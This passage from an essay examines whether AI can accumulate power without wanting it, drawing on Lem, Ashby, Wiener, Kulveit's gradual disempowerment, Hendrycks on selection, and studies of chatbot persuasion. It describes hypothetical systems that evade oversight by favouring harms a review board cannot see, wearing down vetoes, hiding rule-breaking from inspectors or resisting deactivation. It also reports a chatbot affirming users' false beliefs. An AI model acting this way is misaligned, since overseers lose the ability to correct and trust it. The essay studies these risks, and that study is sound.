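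### Whether the box works around the brake

Lem says that the box does not know what it is doing, but also that it finds a new strategy when people halt it. The second remark makes the box sound like a schemer, and if it is one, Lem has not described a machine that governs without wanting to.

The two remarks are about different behaviour. The box would have found and used the correlation with the tooth medicine even if there had never been a board. The effect on fertility is secret only because nobody knows about the mutations. But the box turns to late marriages and small families only because the board has stopped its first plan, which was to put the drug in the water.

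But a machine can respond to a brake without having any concept of one. Suppose the box records how much each measure has lowered the birth rate on average, counting a vetoed measure as zero, and picks the one with the highest average.

| Measure | Fall in births if carried out | How often the board vetoes it | Average fall on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug in the water** | 10% | always | 0% |
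| **Payments to small families** | 4% | half the time | 2% |
| **Tooth medicine** | 3% | never | 3% |

Before the first veto, the drug looks best. Once the box has tried each measure several times, the tooth medicine looks best, although it is the least effective of the three. The board's vetoes removed every measure whose harm was visible, which left the one that the board cannot recognise as harmful. The box arrived at it by keeping averages, and nothing in the box represents the board or the idea of hiding.

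A careful board can therefore make matters worse, because the more reliably it stops visible harms, the more the box relies on ones the board cannot see. A board that understood this might prefer to allow a mild, visible measure such as the payments.

Up to this point the box has the functional goal of keeping living standards steady, but its own authority is not a goal. Power-seeking would begin if the box started interfering with the board's veto. For example, it might publish its plans on public holidays, or send the board so many trivial warnings that the members stopped reading them, because doing these things had led to fewer vetoes.

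Lem comes close to describing this. He says the box might gradually lower people's intelligence, since intelligent people make its work harder and it would aim to reduce their number. He mentions this in the same sentence as the short tails, as if both were side effects. But the tails would be an accident, whereas a box that made people duller *because* dull people object less would be protecting its power. To tell which kind of box they had, people would need to find out whether its behaviour depended on its effect on the brake.

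Lem's story therefore supports the growth claim if the new strategies come from a search through possible measures, as in the table. But nothing in the story guarantees that the search will stop at such measures. If the box can try wearing down the board, and doing so improves the record, the same averaging will favour that strategy.

### Why a regulator's task attracts authority

A machine that began by supervising steel mills ends up influencing how many children people have. Lem says this happens because a very complex system needs a very complex regulator. The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby had given this idea an exact form in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He called it the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of different states something can be in.

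Ashby describes a game between two players, a source of disturbances and a regulator. A table has a row for every disturbance, a column for every response, and an outcome in each cell. The first player chooses a row, and the regulator sees the choice and then picks a column. Suppose no outcome occurs twice in the same column. If there are $r$ disturbances and $c$ responses, the regulator can then obtain any particular outcome for at most $c$ disturbances, so there must be at least $r/c$ different outcomes across all the disturbances.

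For example, 12 disturbances and 3 responses leave at least 12/3 = 4 outcomes. A reservoir might lose exactly 1 centimetre every night to the town it supplies, and gain a whole number of centimetres from 1 to 12 each day from rain. The keeper wants a net rise of 1 centimetre each day to offset the nightly loss, but the gate can release only 0, 1 or 2 centimetres.

| Rain adds (cm) | Keeper releases (cm) | Net rise (cm) |
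|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 0, 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 0, 1 or 2 | 4 |
| 7, 8 or 9 | 0, 1 or 2 | 7 |
| 10, 11 or 12 | 0, 1 or 2 | 10 |

However the keeper uses the three settings, at least four outcomes remain possible. The keeper needs 12 settings, from 0 to 11, to get a net rise of 1 centimetre whatever the weather.

Ashby usually measures variety in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction:

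$$V_O \geq V_D - V_R$$

Here $V_D$ is the variety of the disturbances, $V_R$ the variety of the responses and $V_O$ the variety of the outcomes. In base-2 logarithms, the reservoir has about 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits of variety left, which again means four outcomes.

The extra settings can harm other people. Releasing 2 centimetres may affect nobody, but releasing 11 could flood the meadows downstream. A keeper who has to hold the level constant therefore needs permission to flood the farmers, even if the keeper doesn't want power over them. Similarly, if people ask Lem's box to keep living standards steady whatever happens, including when the population grows, it will need measures that affect births.

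The law also lets us calculate how much a brake reduces control. If the farmers obtain a ban on releasing more than 5 centimetres, the keeper has six settings left and can at best limit the outcomes to two, a rise of 1 centimetre or of 7. Each further ban makes the level less steady or, at best, leaves it as steady as before. Lem describes the same problem with a board that intervenes too often. With this gate and this rainfall, the keeper cannot both protect the farmers and hold the level constant.

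The law has assumptions, and people can often change the facts behind them. It requires that under any fixed response, different disturbances have different outcomes. Often they do not, because something absorbs the difference, as a tortoise's shell absorbs many kinds of blow. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online summary of the principle, therefore subtracts a further term $K$ for this buffering:

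$$V_O \geq V_D - V_R - K$$

If a marsh beside the reservoir soaked up enough water that two different amounts of rain produced each rise, three settings might be enough to reduce the outcomes to two. Savings, spare stock and insurance buffer an economy in a similar way.

The regulator must also see the disturbance before it responds. A railway signalman in fog may have all the levers he needs and still not know where the trains are. Ashby assumes that somebody other than the regulator has already decided which outcomes are acceptable. And the law sets only a minimum number of responses. Extra responses do not help if they are the wrong ones, so a regulator that performs badly may not need more authority.

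The law describes how entries in a table can be arranged. It does not give anyone the extra responses, and it would hold even if people refused every request from the keeper. People can decide to live with a reservoir that varies, build higher banks, or divide the work among several keepers who answer to different towns. The decision to add budgets to the scheduler's task belonged to the directors of the insurance office, though the law helps explain why they were tempted, since a program that controls both rosters and budgets can handle more kinds of surprise than one that controls only rosters.

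Ashby also noticed that good regulation keeps people uninformed. In a room with the blinds drawn and perfect air conditioning, nobody can tell how hot it is outside. The family of a skilled earner may live through hard times without realising it. People under a good regulator will likewise hear little about the dangers it is dealing with, or how near it is to failing, unless they try to find out. This effect supports Lem's concern about hidden rule better than his story about mutations does, because it happens whenever regulation goes well and requires no unlucky coincidence. The manager who stopped reading the rosters became uninformed in this way.

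### What Lem rejects and what he accepts

In *Existential Technologies*, an essay on Lem's book, Konior interprets cryptocracy as leaving too much responsibility to machines. Lem uses the term more narrowly, to mean rule by measures that the public does not know about. Such secrecy is one of his reasons for rejecting rule by machine.

A regulator can choose only among the states that a society's basic rules allow. If private ownership is untouchable, for instance, there are fewer ways to prevent booms and slumps, and force may be the only way left to keep order. Lem compares such order to a collapsing building held together by iron clamps. But if the regulator is allowed to change the basic rules, the one running Beer's steel mill might recommend to the mill's owners that the steel industry be nationalised.

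Another is that a part of a machine needs only the information its function requires, while people want to understand the society they live in, including the parts that an engineer would say they don't need to know about. Lem also argues that societies change their goals. A regulator that shares its builders' goals might come into conflict with their grandchildren, who may care more about exploring space, for example, than about living longer. He concludes that government by machine is possible but undesirable.

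The arguments about knowledge and changing goals hold up best, because they would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. People in a perfectly run society would still be unable to choose a different one. They would be much like the slave with the benevolent master, except that their master would never have wanted to own anyone.

Lem is happy for machines to do particular economic and administrative tasks. He also wants scientists to model societies with them, so that they can answer questions too complex for people to answer alone. In both cases, he thinks people should still make the decisions.

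That is sensible, but his own story shows how hard it is to keep to that limit. The steel mill and the office roster were both particular economic tasks. Even a model that only gives advice can end up deciding things, if its advice is usually good and nobody can follow the reasoning. The official who approves the advice still has the right to refuse it, but no grounds for doing so. Lem tells people to keep the decisions but doesn't explain how.

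### Dependence without ambition

The idea that machines could rule without wanting to is a century older than Lem's book. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The English writer Samuel Butler wrote it while farming sheep in the colony. He treats machines as a new kingdom of life, in which small watches descend from the great clocks of the thirteenth century, and predicts that machines will succeed humans as masters of the earth.

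Butler's machines have no wants, and he says that "ambition will never torture them". They gain ground because every day more people spend their lives feeding, repairing and improving them. He expects humans to become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and to be treated well, since the machines will need people to build and maintain them. He then calls for the immediate destruction of every machine. He says that if anyone replies that this is impossible, it shows that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

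The letter is partly a joke, and its argument moves too quickly from dependence to servitude. People also depend on wheat without being ruled by it. A stoker who shovels coal into a steam engine is obeying the employer who pays him. But Butler's closing challenge raises the useful question of whether people could still get rid of the machines if they chose to. The insurance office could have done so until the clerk left.

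Lem's box keeps a quantity steady and tries another method when one fails. Nothing in Butler's account does this. A steam engine does nothing about population growth, and wheat does not respond to a failed harvest. So "governs" fits the box better than the engine, even if people depend equally on both.

### Dubarle's governing machine and Wiener's reply

The French Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle proposed a governing machine sixteen years before Lem's book. Futuribles' short profile, *DUBARLE Dominique*, describes him as a philosopher trained in mathematical logic. His proposal appeared in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, in a review of Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics*, which had come out a few weeks earlier. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, calls the idea a dystopia at the birth of computing.

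Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner* that would collect data on production and markets, combine them with average human psychology, and work out how events would probably develop. Such a machine might make up for the human brain's inadequacy in dealing with politics. A state with one would be the best-informed player in every game, and could offer all the others a choice between ruin and cooperation on its terms.

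He doubted that this would happen soon, because people change the rules of social life as they play, often in reaction to what has just happened. Opinion polls had just failed to predict the result of the 1948 American election. He thought people would become predictable enough only if most of them were ignorant, so that a skilled player could exploit them, or if they agreed to leave their decisions to a few privileged players. Lem's box depends on both conditions. The drug in the water requires ignorance, and the box has its position because people agreed to let it decide.

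Wiener quoted the review at length and replied that the machine was not frightening in itself, because it was far too crude to take control of humanity. He feared instead that some people would use such machines to control the rest, or that political leaders would govern by methods as indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had devised them. He also warned against taking Butler too seriously, since nobody in Butler's time understood how automatic machines behave.

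Part of Ashby's theory supports Wiener. If a regulator can produce any outcome whatever the disturbance, whoever chooses the outcome has complete control over it. For example, if a keeper can hold the reservoir at any level, the official who chooses the level controls it completely. So if a government's machine worked perfectly, the people who set its targets would hold the power.

But the people who set the target would control only what it specifies. An official who chooses the water level does not decide what happens to the meadows, and nobody in Lem's story chose for children to have tails. Wiener's reply covers intended effects, while Lem is mostly concerned with unintended ones. Wiener also said the machine was too crude, but he was describing the machines of his day, and the technology has since advanced.

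Wiener shared some of Lem's concern. He wrote that a machine which can learn will not necessarily decide as people would have decided, or in a way they would accept. He compared handing responsibility to such a machine to throwing it to the winds and finding it "coming back seated on the whirlwind". He thought the same about bureaucracies, armies and corporations, which he described as machines made of people. A large ministry could therefore do most of what Lem's box does and produce many of the same unintended effects, though probably more slowly. Its staff could also explain parts of it to each other.

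### Golem XIV and the safety of indifference

Lem returned to the subject in a 1973 story in which a machine's indifference to power is supposed to keep people safe. *Imaginary Magnitude* gives a mock history of American military computing. The armed forces hand their computers more and more decisions, partly because human officers slow down the defence system. They then spend $276 billion on machines meant to guarantee the supremacy of the United States, and build obedience to the President into them the way evolution built basic urges into people.

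The most advanced machines will not cooperate, and in one character's view the government has paid for a set of philosophers. Golem XII insults a Senate commission, and the military dismantles it. Its successor, Golem XIV, announces that it has no interest in American supremacy and does not change its mind when its owners threaten to dismantle it too. Another machine, Honest Annie, stops answering questions.

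In a passage that Brown quotes, the narrator explains that Golem XIV has no interest in questions of power, "thanks to which" humanity is in no danger of a takeover. Zador and LeCun offer the same reassurance. This reassurance appears to contradict *Summa Technologiae*, where a box that also has no interest in power comes to rule a country.

The box does its job, so people give it a larger one, whereas Golem XIV refuses to discuss strategy, which is its job, so nobody can come to depend on it. That refusal is at least part of what protects humanity in the story, and a machine could be just as indifferent to power and still do everything its owners asked. The narrator's own history includes a better example of such a machine, Golem VI. In 2020 it acted as supreme commander in the Atlantic alliance's worldwide manoeuvres and defeated a team of the finest West Point graduates. The Pentagon had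 no complaint about it except that it wanted a better machine.

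## How delegation and selection increase influence

Lem's box had one set of owners and one board that could halt it. In most AI adoption today, each firm, ministry or user decides only for itself, and no board reviews the combined effect. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these decisions could add up to gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people step by step until they lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state.

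### The argument, premise by premise

In outline, the argument runs as follows.

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people.
2. AI can do what people now do for them, which removes the need.
3. Competition punishes those who hold back from replacing people with AI.
4. When people lose influence in the economy, culture or the state, they become likelier to lose it in the other two.
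5. So people could lose most of their influence over all three, even if nobody intends it.

The four premises are all empirical, but the evidence for them varies a great deal.

Institutions currently need people. Pay for work has made up about 60% of US gross domestic product (GDP) for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need protects people even when they do nothing to protect themselves. An employer who wants workers has to pay them even if they never strike, and a government that wants taxes has a reason to educate future taxpayers.

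It is harder to show that institutions serve people *because* they need them. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and so can ignore their citizens more easily. But Norway has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. Pensioners do little paid work in any country, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that votes count only as long as officials, judges and soldiers act on the result, and that AI could replace those people too. No state has ever run without people, so nobody can check this. The premise has reasonable support when institutions need people slightly less, but it is a guess about what would happen if they stopped needing people at all.

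The premise that AI can replace people is a forecast. Labour's share of GDP has stayed steady through a century of new machinery, which counts against it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines, like the pocket calculator, left people other work to do, and that AI may not. They illustrate this with a model, based on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise for years and then collapse before automation is complete. If that model is right, rising wages could not refute the forecast until very late, so Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking other quantities, including the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

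Competition spreads methods that save money. Kulveit and colleagues add that merely expecting AI can lead a firm to depend on it. A firm that thinks AI will soon do its translation stops training translators, and a few years later it needs the AI. There is weaker evidence that competition rewards firms for giving up oversight. An agent that places large unnecessary orders, as Luna did in San Francisco, costs its owner money, and a rival with a human buyer might do better. Monopolies, public services and licensed professions can also put off delegating to AI for a long time without failing.

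Kulveit and colleagues support the claim that losses spread by citing the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence both laws and public attitudes. They also argue that a remedy in one area can do damage in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can buy things again, but they now depend on the government for their living, while the government gets its revenue from AI companies instead of from them. The argument about revenue is good, but the historical examples are less decisive, because influence has also spread in people's favour, as when voters got governments to break up monopolies. Nobody has measured which tendency would be stronger.

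The mild form of this conclusion is "relative" disempowerment, in which people stay rich, or even get richer, but have less and less say in what the economy does. The severe form is "absolute" disempowerment, in which people cannot afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The premises support the mild form more directly, because the severe form also requires governments to let people go without necessities. A government might keep providing these long after its citizens have lost their influence over it.

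### A market that nobody steers

A simple calculation shows how competition can produce a result that no competitor wants. Suppose firms that delegate their decisions to AI grow by 10% a year and all other firms grow by 2%. Delegating firms start with 5% of the market. If $s_t$ is their share after $t$ years, then

$$\frac{s_t}{1-s_t} = \frac{0.05}{0.95}\left(\frac{1.10}{1.02}\right)^{t}$$

The left side is the ratio of the delegating firms' business to everyone else's. It starts at 1/19 and grows by about 7.8% a year. The two groups do equal business when the ratio reaches 1, so it has to grow 19-fold, which takes ln 19 / ln(1.10/1.02) ≈ 2.944/0.0755 ≈ 39 years.

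| Year | Delegating firms' share | Growth of the whole market |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 10% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 19% | 3.5% |
| 30 | 34% | 4.7% |
| 39 | 50% | 6.0% |
| 60 | 83% | 8.6% |

In this example, AI runs a growing share of the market because the firms that delegate to it grow faster, even though no firm changes its methods. The firms don't need to care about that share, and the programs don't need any goal concerning the market. Owners' desire for profits and customers' desire for low prices still play a part, but nobody has to want machines to be in charge.

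The last column helps explain why people might not object. Growth speeds up every year, so by the usual measures the economy is doing better than ever. Kulveit and colleagues expect prosperity to hide relative disempowerment in the same way.

Imitation makes the process much faster. If 2% of the remaining business switches to delegation each year, the delegating firms reach half the market in about 16 years instead of 39. At 5% a year, they take 9 years. Imitation matters most at the beginning. In a market of 100 units, the delegating firms' own growth adds 0.5 units in the first year, while imitation at the 2% rate adds about 1.9.

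Regulation can stop the process without banning delegation by removing the advantage delegation gives firms. Suppose a law requires a person to review important decisions, and the cost cuts the delegating firms' growth from 10% to 4%. Without imitation, they would then need about 152 years to reach half the market. If the cost cut their growth to 2%, matching other firms' growth, their share would stay at 5%. However, the same formula applies to countries. A country that held its firms to 2% would shrink relative to one that allowed 10%, so Kulveit and colleagues think such rules need international agreement. They also warn that the more profit a rule costs firms, the more reason they have to evade it.

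The example makes a strong assumption that an advantage of eight percentage points lasts for decades. Firms may gain most from the first tasks they delegate and much less from later ones. Market share also doesn't measure how much control owners have lost, since a firm whose owners could take back its decisions next month can have the same share as one whose owners no longer know how to make them.

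### Schmookler's tribes and Critch's production web

In *The Parable of the Tribes*, Schmookler (1984) uses a similar argument to explain the history of civilisation. He imagines several neighbouring tribes, all but one of which choose peace. The remaining tribe sets out to conquer the others. It destroys one and absorbs another. A third flees to poorer land, and a fourth defends itself but has to become more like the aggressor to do so. In all four cases the aggressor's way of life spreads. Schmookler argues that no tribe can secure peace on its own, because any one tribe can force all the others to compete for power.

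Firms that refuse to delegate face much the same four outcomes as the tribes in the parable. They can go bankrupt, sell themselves to a competitor, retreat to a niche such as handmade furniture, or copy their rivals. In the parable, one tribe that wants power is enough to force the others to change, but in the market a difference in growth rates forces firms to change without any ambition.

Schmookler compares societies to the British moths that darkened over generations when coal dust covered their surroundings. Predators spotted the pale moths, so dark ones became more common without darkness becoming the purpose of a moth's life. He argues that the struggle between societies could similarly favour the powerful ones for thousands of years, even while most people in them cared more about other things.

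Schmookler's theory is difficult to test because he says weak societies can survive for centuries before a stronger one reaches them. Costa Rica has had no army since 1948, but he could say either that it will eventually fall or that other countries' power protects it. He does allow that government offers an escape. It often serves the powerful, but in his view only government can restrain power for the sake of anything else. Because sovereign states, unlike firms, have no government above them, his argument gives more reason to worry about states that compete to automate than about firms that do.

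The AI researcher Andrew Critch goes further, with an account that does not depend on ambition. He describes processes that lead to the same outcome whichever agents take part. One can test for this by imagining a different participant. If the insurance office had hired another manager, or bought its scheduler from another vendor, it might well have ended up in the same position. If so, the particular wishes of the manager or the vendor do not explain the result.

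Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell give an example called the "production web", which Kulveit and colleagues quote. Companies automate to work faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because people slow deals down. Eventually these companies supply each other with everything they need, and have no reason related to production or sales to look after people. Critch (2024) estimates a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control and dies out in some such way. This is a personal estimate, and it doesn't follow from the mechanism.

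One objection is that automated companies would still have human shareholders, who would want dividends and could vote for a change of course. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's reply that the English landed aristocracy owned most of the wealth before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is imperfect because the entrepreneurs owned their factories, whereas human shareholders would still legally own the automated companies. The production web therefore also requires either that owners stop paying attention or that their legal rights no longer give them control.

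Much of the desire also remains when a participant is replaced, since any manager would want to save time and any vendor would want customers. Critch's processes don't depend on any *particular* agent's wishes, but most of them would stop if everyone lost interest in money.

### What people hand over to Claude

Individuals can also delegate decisions, including private ones. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, and the other two authors had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

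AI models checked conversations with Claude for three risks. A conversation might leave someone with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with Claude's, or lead them to act against their own values. The models rated each risk as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but with only four levels, one level can be the difference between moderate and severe.

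Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude assured users they were right to think the authorities were spying on them. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software.

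The study mostly measured risk, because a transcript seldom reveals what the user did next. In 0.048% of conversations there were signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% that the user had acted against their values, such as by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as minimums, since people who regret following advice may never come back to say so.

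Claude rarely had to push users, because they asked it questions such as "what should I say" or "am I wrong", accepted the answer and returned for the next one. The manager in the insurance office came to rely on the scheduler in the same way.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where users had judged or acted against their own values, and the researchers often recognised these cases by the user's regret.

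A company that trained its chatbot to earn good ratings might therefore make it more disempowering without intending to. Sharma and colleagues tested this on a preference model, a program developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. So this preference model did not strongly reproduce the ratings' tendency to favour disempowering answers, but it did not correct it either.

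The risky conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell why, but the mix of users who leave ratings may have changed.

These results support the claim that people hand over judgement willingly, but they provide little evidence about institutions. A person can let Claude write a break-up message without weakening democracy, and a bank could automate all its lending while every employee kept accurate beliefs and a clear conscience. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the harms they measured.

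### Albania's AI minister

Albania's appointment of an AI minister, the best-known case of a state giving AI a public office, is weaker evidence than it sounds. Prime Minister Edi Rama gave the post to an AI system called Diella in September 2025. He promised that Diella would make public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services, "100 percent free of corruption", according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*.

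Diella had started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the website for public services. The Albanian Government counts 972,000 interactions by that September, and 36,000 documents with Diella's digital seal. Another law firm's note, Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*, points out that the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, and describes the appointment as symbolic.

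Diella still had the title of minister in November 2026, when it presented a new system of centralised procurement in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Rama said at the launch that technology would support every step but people would still make the decisions, according to the state Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has described AI in procurement as an aim for the following autumn, which implies that it was not yet in use. Investigators are looking into alleged bid-rigging at the agency that developed Diella, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

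Diella holds an office but apparently has little of the power that the scheduler had without one. The allegations concern people, so they fit Wiener's fear of the people behind the machine better than they fit gradual disempowerment. Rama's assurance about human decisions would mean less if officials began to approve whatever the system recommended, as the insurance manager did while still signing every roster.

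### Culture and covert persuasion

Kulveit and colleagues argue that culture, like the economy, has served people partly because it depended on them. Ideas used to spread only through people, so an ideology that destroyed its followers could no longer spread. AI systems that write, recommend and summarise could pass on ideas with much less human help.

They give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations and newspapers wrote about them. These conversations and articles then entered the training data of later models, some of which readily imitated Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney spread although nobody at Microsoft wanted it to and it had no plan to spread. It did little harm, and AI companies now usually train their products not to behave that way.

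Chatbots might also change people's opinions without their noticing, which would be more worrying. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 registered voters from three American states. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a specially built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an ordinary version. At the end, some of this second group also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind.

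| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **Change in opinion, in standard deviations** | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| **Change in support in an imaginary vote** | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The single open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hints. The one-point change in the imaginary vote was too small to distinguish from chance.

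This was partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to the website to get participants talking about economics. The hints were also weak. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but did not change their minds any more than the others did. Even so, users in the covert group found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it.

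Velez and colleagues say that their experiment could overstate or understate how well covert persuasion works. They chose an issue on which people change their minds easily and paid participants to keep chatting, so covert persuasion may work even less well in ordinary conditions. On the other hand, they told the chatbot to be discreet and did not train it to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study.

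This makes it less likely that a company could steer a nation's opinions by quietly changing a chatbot's instructions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) did find that chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. But those participants had agreed to discuss politics, which people otherwise seldom do with a chatbot.

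The experiment also leaves parts of the cultural argument untested. It lasted eight weeks and concerned one policy, while Kulveit and colleagues have in mind a world in which AI produces most of what people read and watch. But they have not shown that such a world would be harmful, and the result rules out one of the easier ways it might have caused harm.

Velez and colleagues instructed a chatbot to influence people, but it had very little effect. The Claude users who asked what to text a former partner gave a chatbot far more say in their lives, although nobody had told it to seek influence. The two studies used very different methods, so their numbers are not comparable, but the findings suggest that chatbots gain more influence over people who ask for guidance than over people who don't.

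### Whether selection comes to favour systems that seek influence

In the market example, AI spreads because it is profitable, and it does not matter what the individual systems steer towards. It might matter if some systems behaved in ways that led firms to keep or copy them.

Suppose two vendors sell scheduling programs to offices. One program stores its records in a common format, and the other uses a format that only it can read. Customers find it hard to leave the second program, so after ten years it has more of them than the first, even if its programmers chose the format by accident. Selection has increased its influence without the program seeking any. Now suppose a third program tries different formats, delays and warnings, and keeps whichever ones lead customers to renew. This program has a functional goal of staying in use, and it will probably outlast the second, whose format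 retained customers only by chance. Selection that began among systems that did not seek influence would then have favoured one that does.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised this possibility in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). In a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he writes that training, like competitive economies and ecosystems, can produce "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence. These patterns could come to dominate a system and eventually cause a sudden breakdown. He also describes a slower failure, in which machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, at the expense of things they care about but cannot measure.

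Hendrycks (2023) makes the fullest case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that natural selection operates wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread, not only in biology, and that AI systems do all of this. In a story he labels speculative, one company tells its agent not to break the law, and a less responsible one tells its agent not to get *caught* breaking the law. The second agent has more options, so it usually does better, and other companies copy it. Agents that resist deactivation, or that make themselves essential to power grids and financial systems, also last longer than those that don't. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will probably be "selfish", meaning they pursue their own interests with little regard for people.

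One objection is that AI development looks more like breeding than natural selection. Natural selection has no foresight, whereas developers choose what to build, test it before they sell it, and can withdraw it afterwards. Breeders made dogs more obedient than wolves, and customers mostly want obedient software too. Hendrycks replies that each developer controls only its own systems, while competition determines whose systems spread, so a careful company cannot stop a careless one from selling something more profitable.

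The strength of that reply depends on how often the careless company's agents get caught. Suppose strict agents grow in number by 10% a year and agents with looser rules by 12%. If inspectors find and remove a fraction $q$ of the loose agents each year, the number of loose agents grows by a factor of $1.12(1-q)$, which is less than 1.10 once $q$ is above about 1.8%. Strict agents would therefore spread faster if inspectors removed one loose agent in fifty each year, so selection for bad behaviour is fairly easy to reverse when the advantage is this small.

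But inspectors can remove only the agents they recognise as rule-breakers. If some of the loose agents hide their rule-breaking, inspections will remove the others and leave the hidden rule-breakers to spread. The board in Lem's story similarly removed every measure except the one whose harm it could not see. Dog breeders face less of this problem because biting is easy to notice.

The objection therefore shows that competition won't necessarily produce systems that seek influence. It still could, because developers select for whatever they measure, and this may bring other traits with it. Claude's users rated conversations higher when they risked misleading them, so a developer who relied on ratings alone would have selected for that risk without knowing it.

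## Whether only a being with desires can seek power

The scheduling program that keeps whatever leads customers to renew acts much as if it wanted to stay in use. Someone who accepts the desire claim would reply that the program can't be seeking anything, because it wants nothing. The full argument has three premises.

1. To seek power is to act in order to gain or keep it, either for its own sake or for its use.
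2. Acting in order to get something requires a desire.
3. Desire requires something that machines lack.
4. So machines do not seek power.

The conclusion that machines don't threaten human control also depends on the premise that only power-seekers threaten it, which the office scheduler example gives reason to doubt. A more careful sceptic could argue instead that power nobody sought tends to be small or easy to take back. This may be true, but it is a claim about institutions, so no fact about the inside of a machine could establish it.

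The second premise is true only if "desire" has a broad meaning. A woman might stand for the parish council out of duty and dread every meeting, so she seeks the seat without wanting it in the everyday sense. In 1963 the American philosopher Donald Davidson used the term "pro attitudes" for a wider category that includes moral views and social conventions as well as urges. She has a pro attitude, so the premise holds for her if "desire" covers all of these. But the broader the meaning, the harder it is to be sure that machines have no desires. An argument that uses the broad meaning in the second premise and a narrow one, such as conscious craving, in the third shows nothing about machines.

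### Searle's computers without motives

The American philosopher John Searle gave the most sweeping version of the third premise in his 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of machines far more capable than people. Hibbard's *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014) quotes him as saying that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". According to The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Searle thought people need not fear computers "intentionally setting out on their own to destroy us".

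His reason was that some facts hold whatever anyone thinks, while others depend on observers. A mountain would have the same height if there were no people, but a banknote is money only because people treat it as money. A summary for students, COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)*, gives his example of a computer that adds 2 and 2 and outputs a 4, which means nothing until a person interprets it. In a later exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle said that the information in books, computers and temperature gauges also depends on conscious minds. By this reasoning, a thirsty woman wants water whatever anyone thinks about her, but a chess program "wants" to win only because people describe it that way.

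Even if Searle is right about desire, his distinction does not separate dangerous machines from safe ones. A mark on a screen means four only because people interpret it that way, but a computer that opened a floodgate would flood the valley even if nobody were left to interpret its program. Searle's reassurance is true because of the word "intentionally". A computer that intends nothing could still destroy people, though not intentionally.

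Another American philosopher, Daniel Dennett, denied that real desires are anything more than what Searle would call a useful description. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expecting it to act to get what it wants. If this reliably works, then in Dennett's view the thing has beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to discover. For example, someone playing against a chess program can predict, without knowing its code, that it won't give away its queen.

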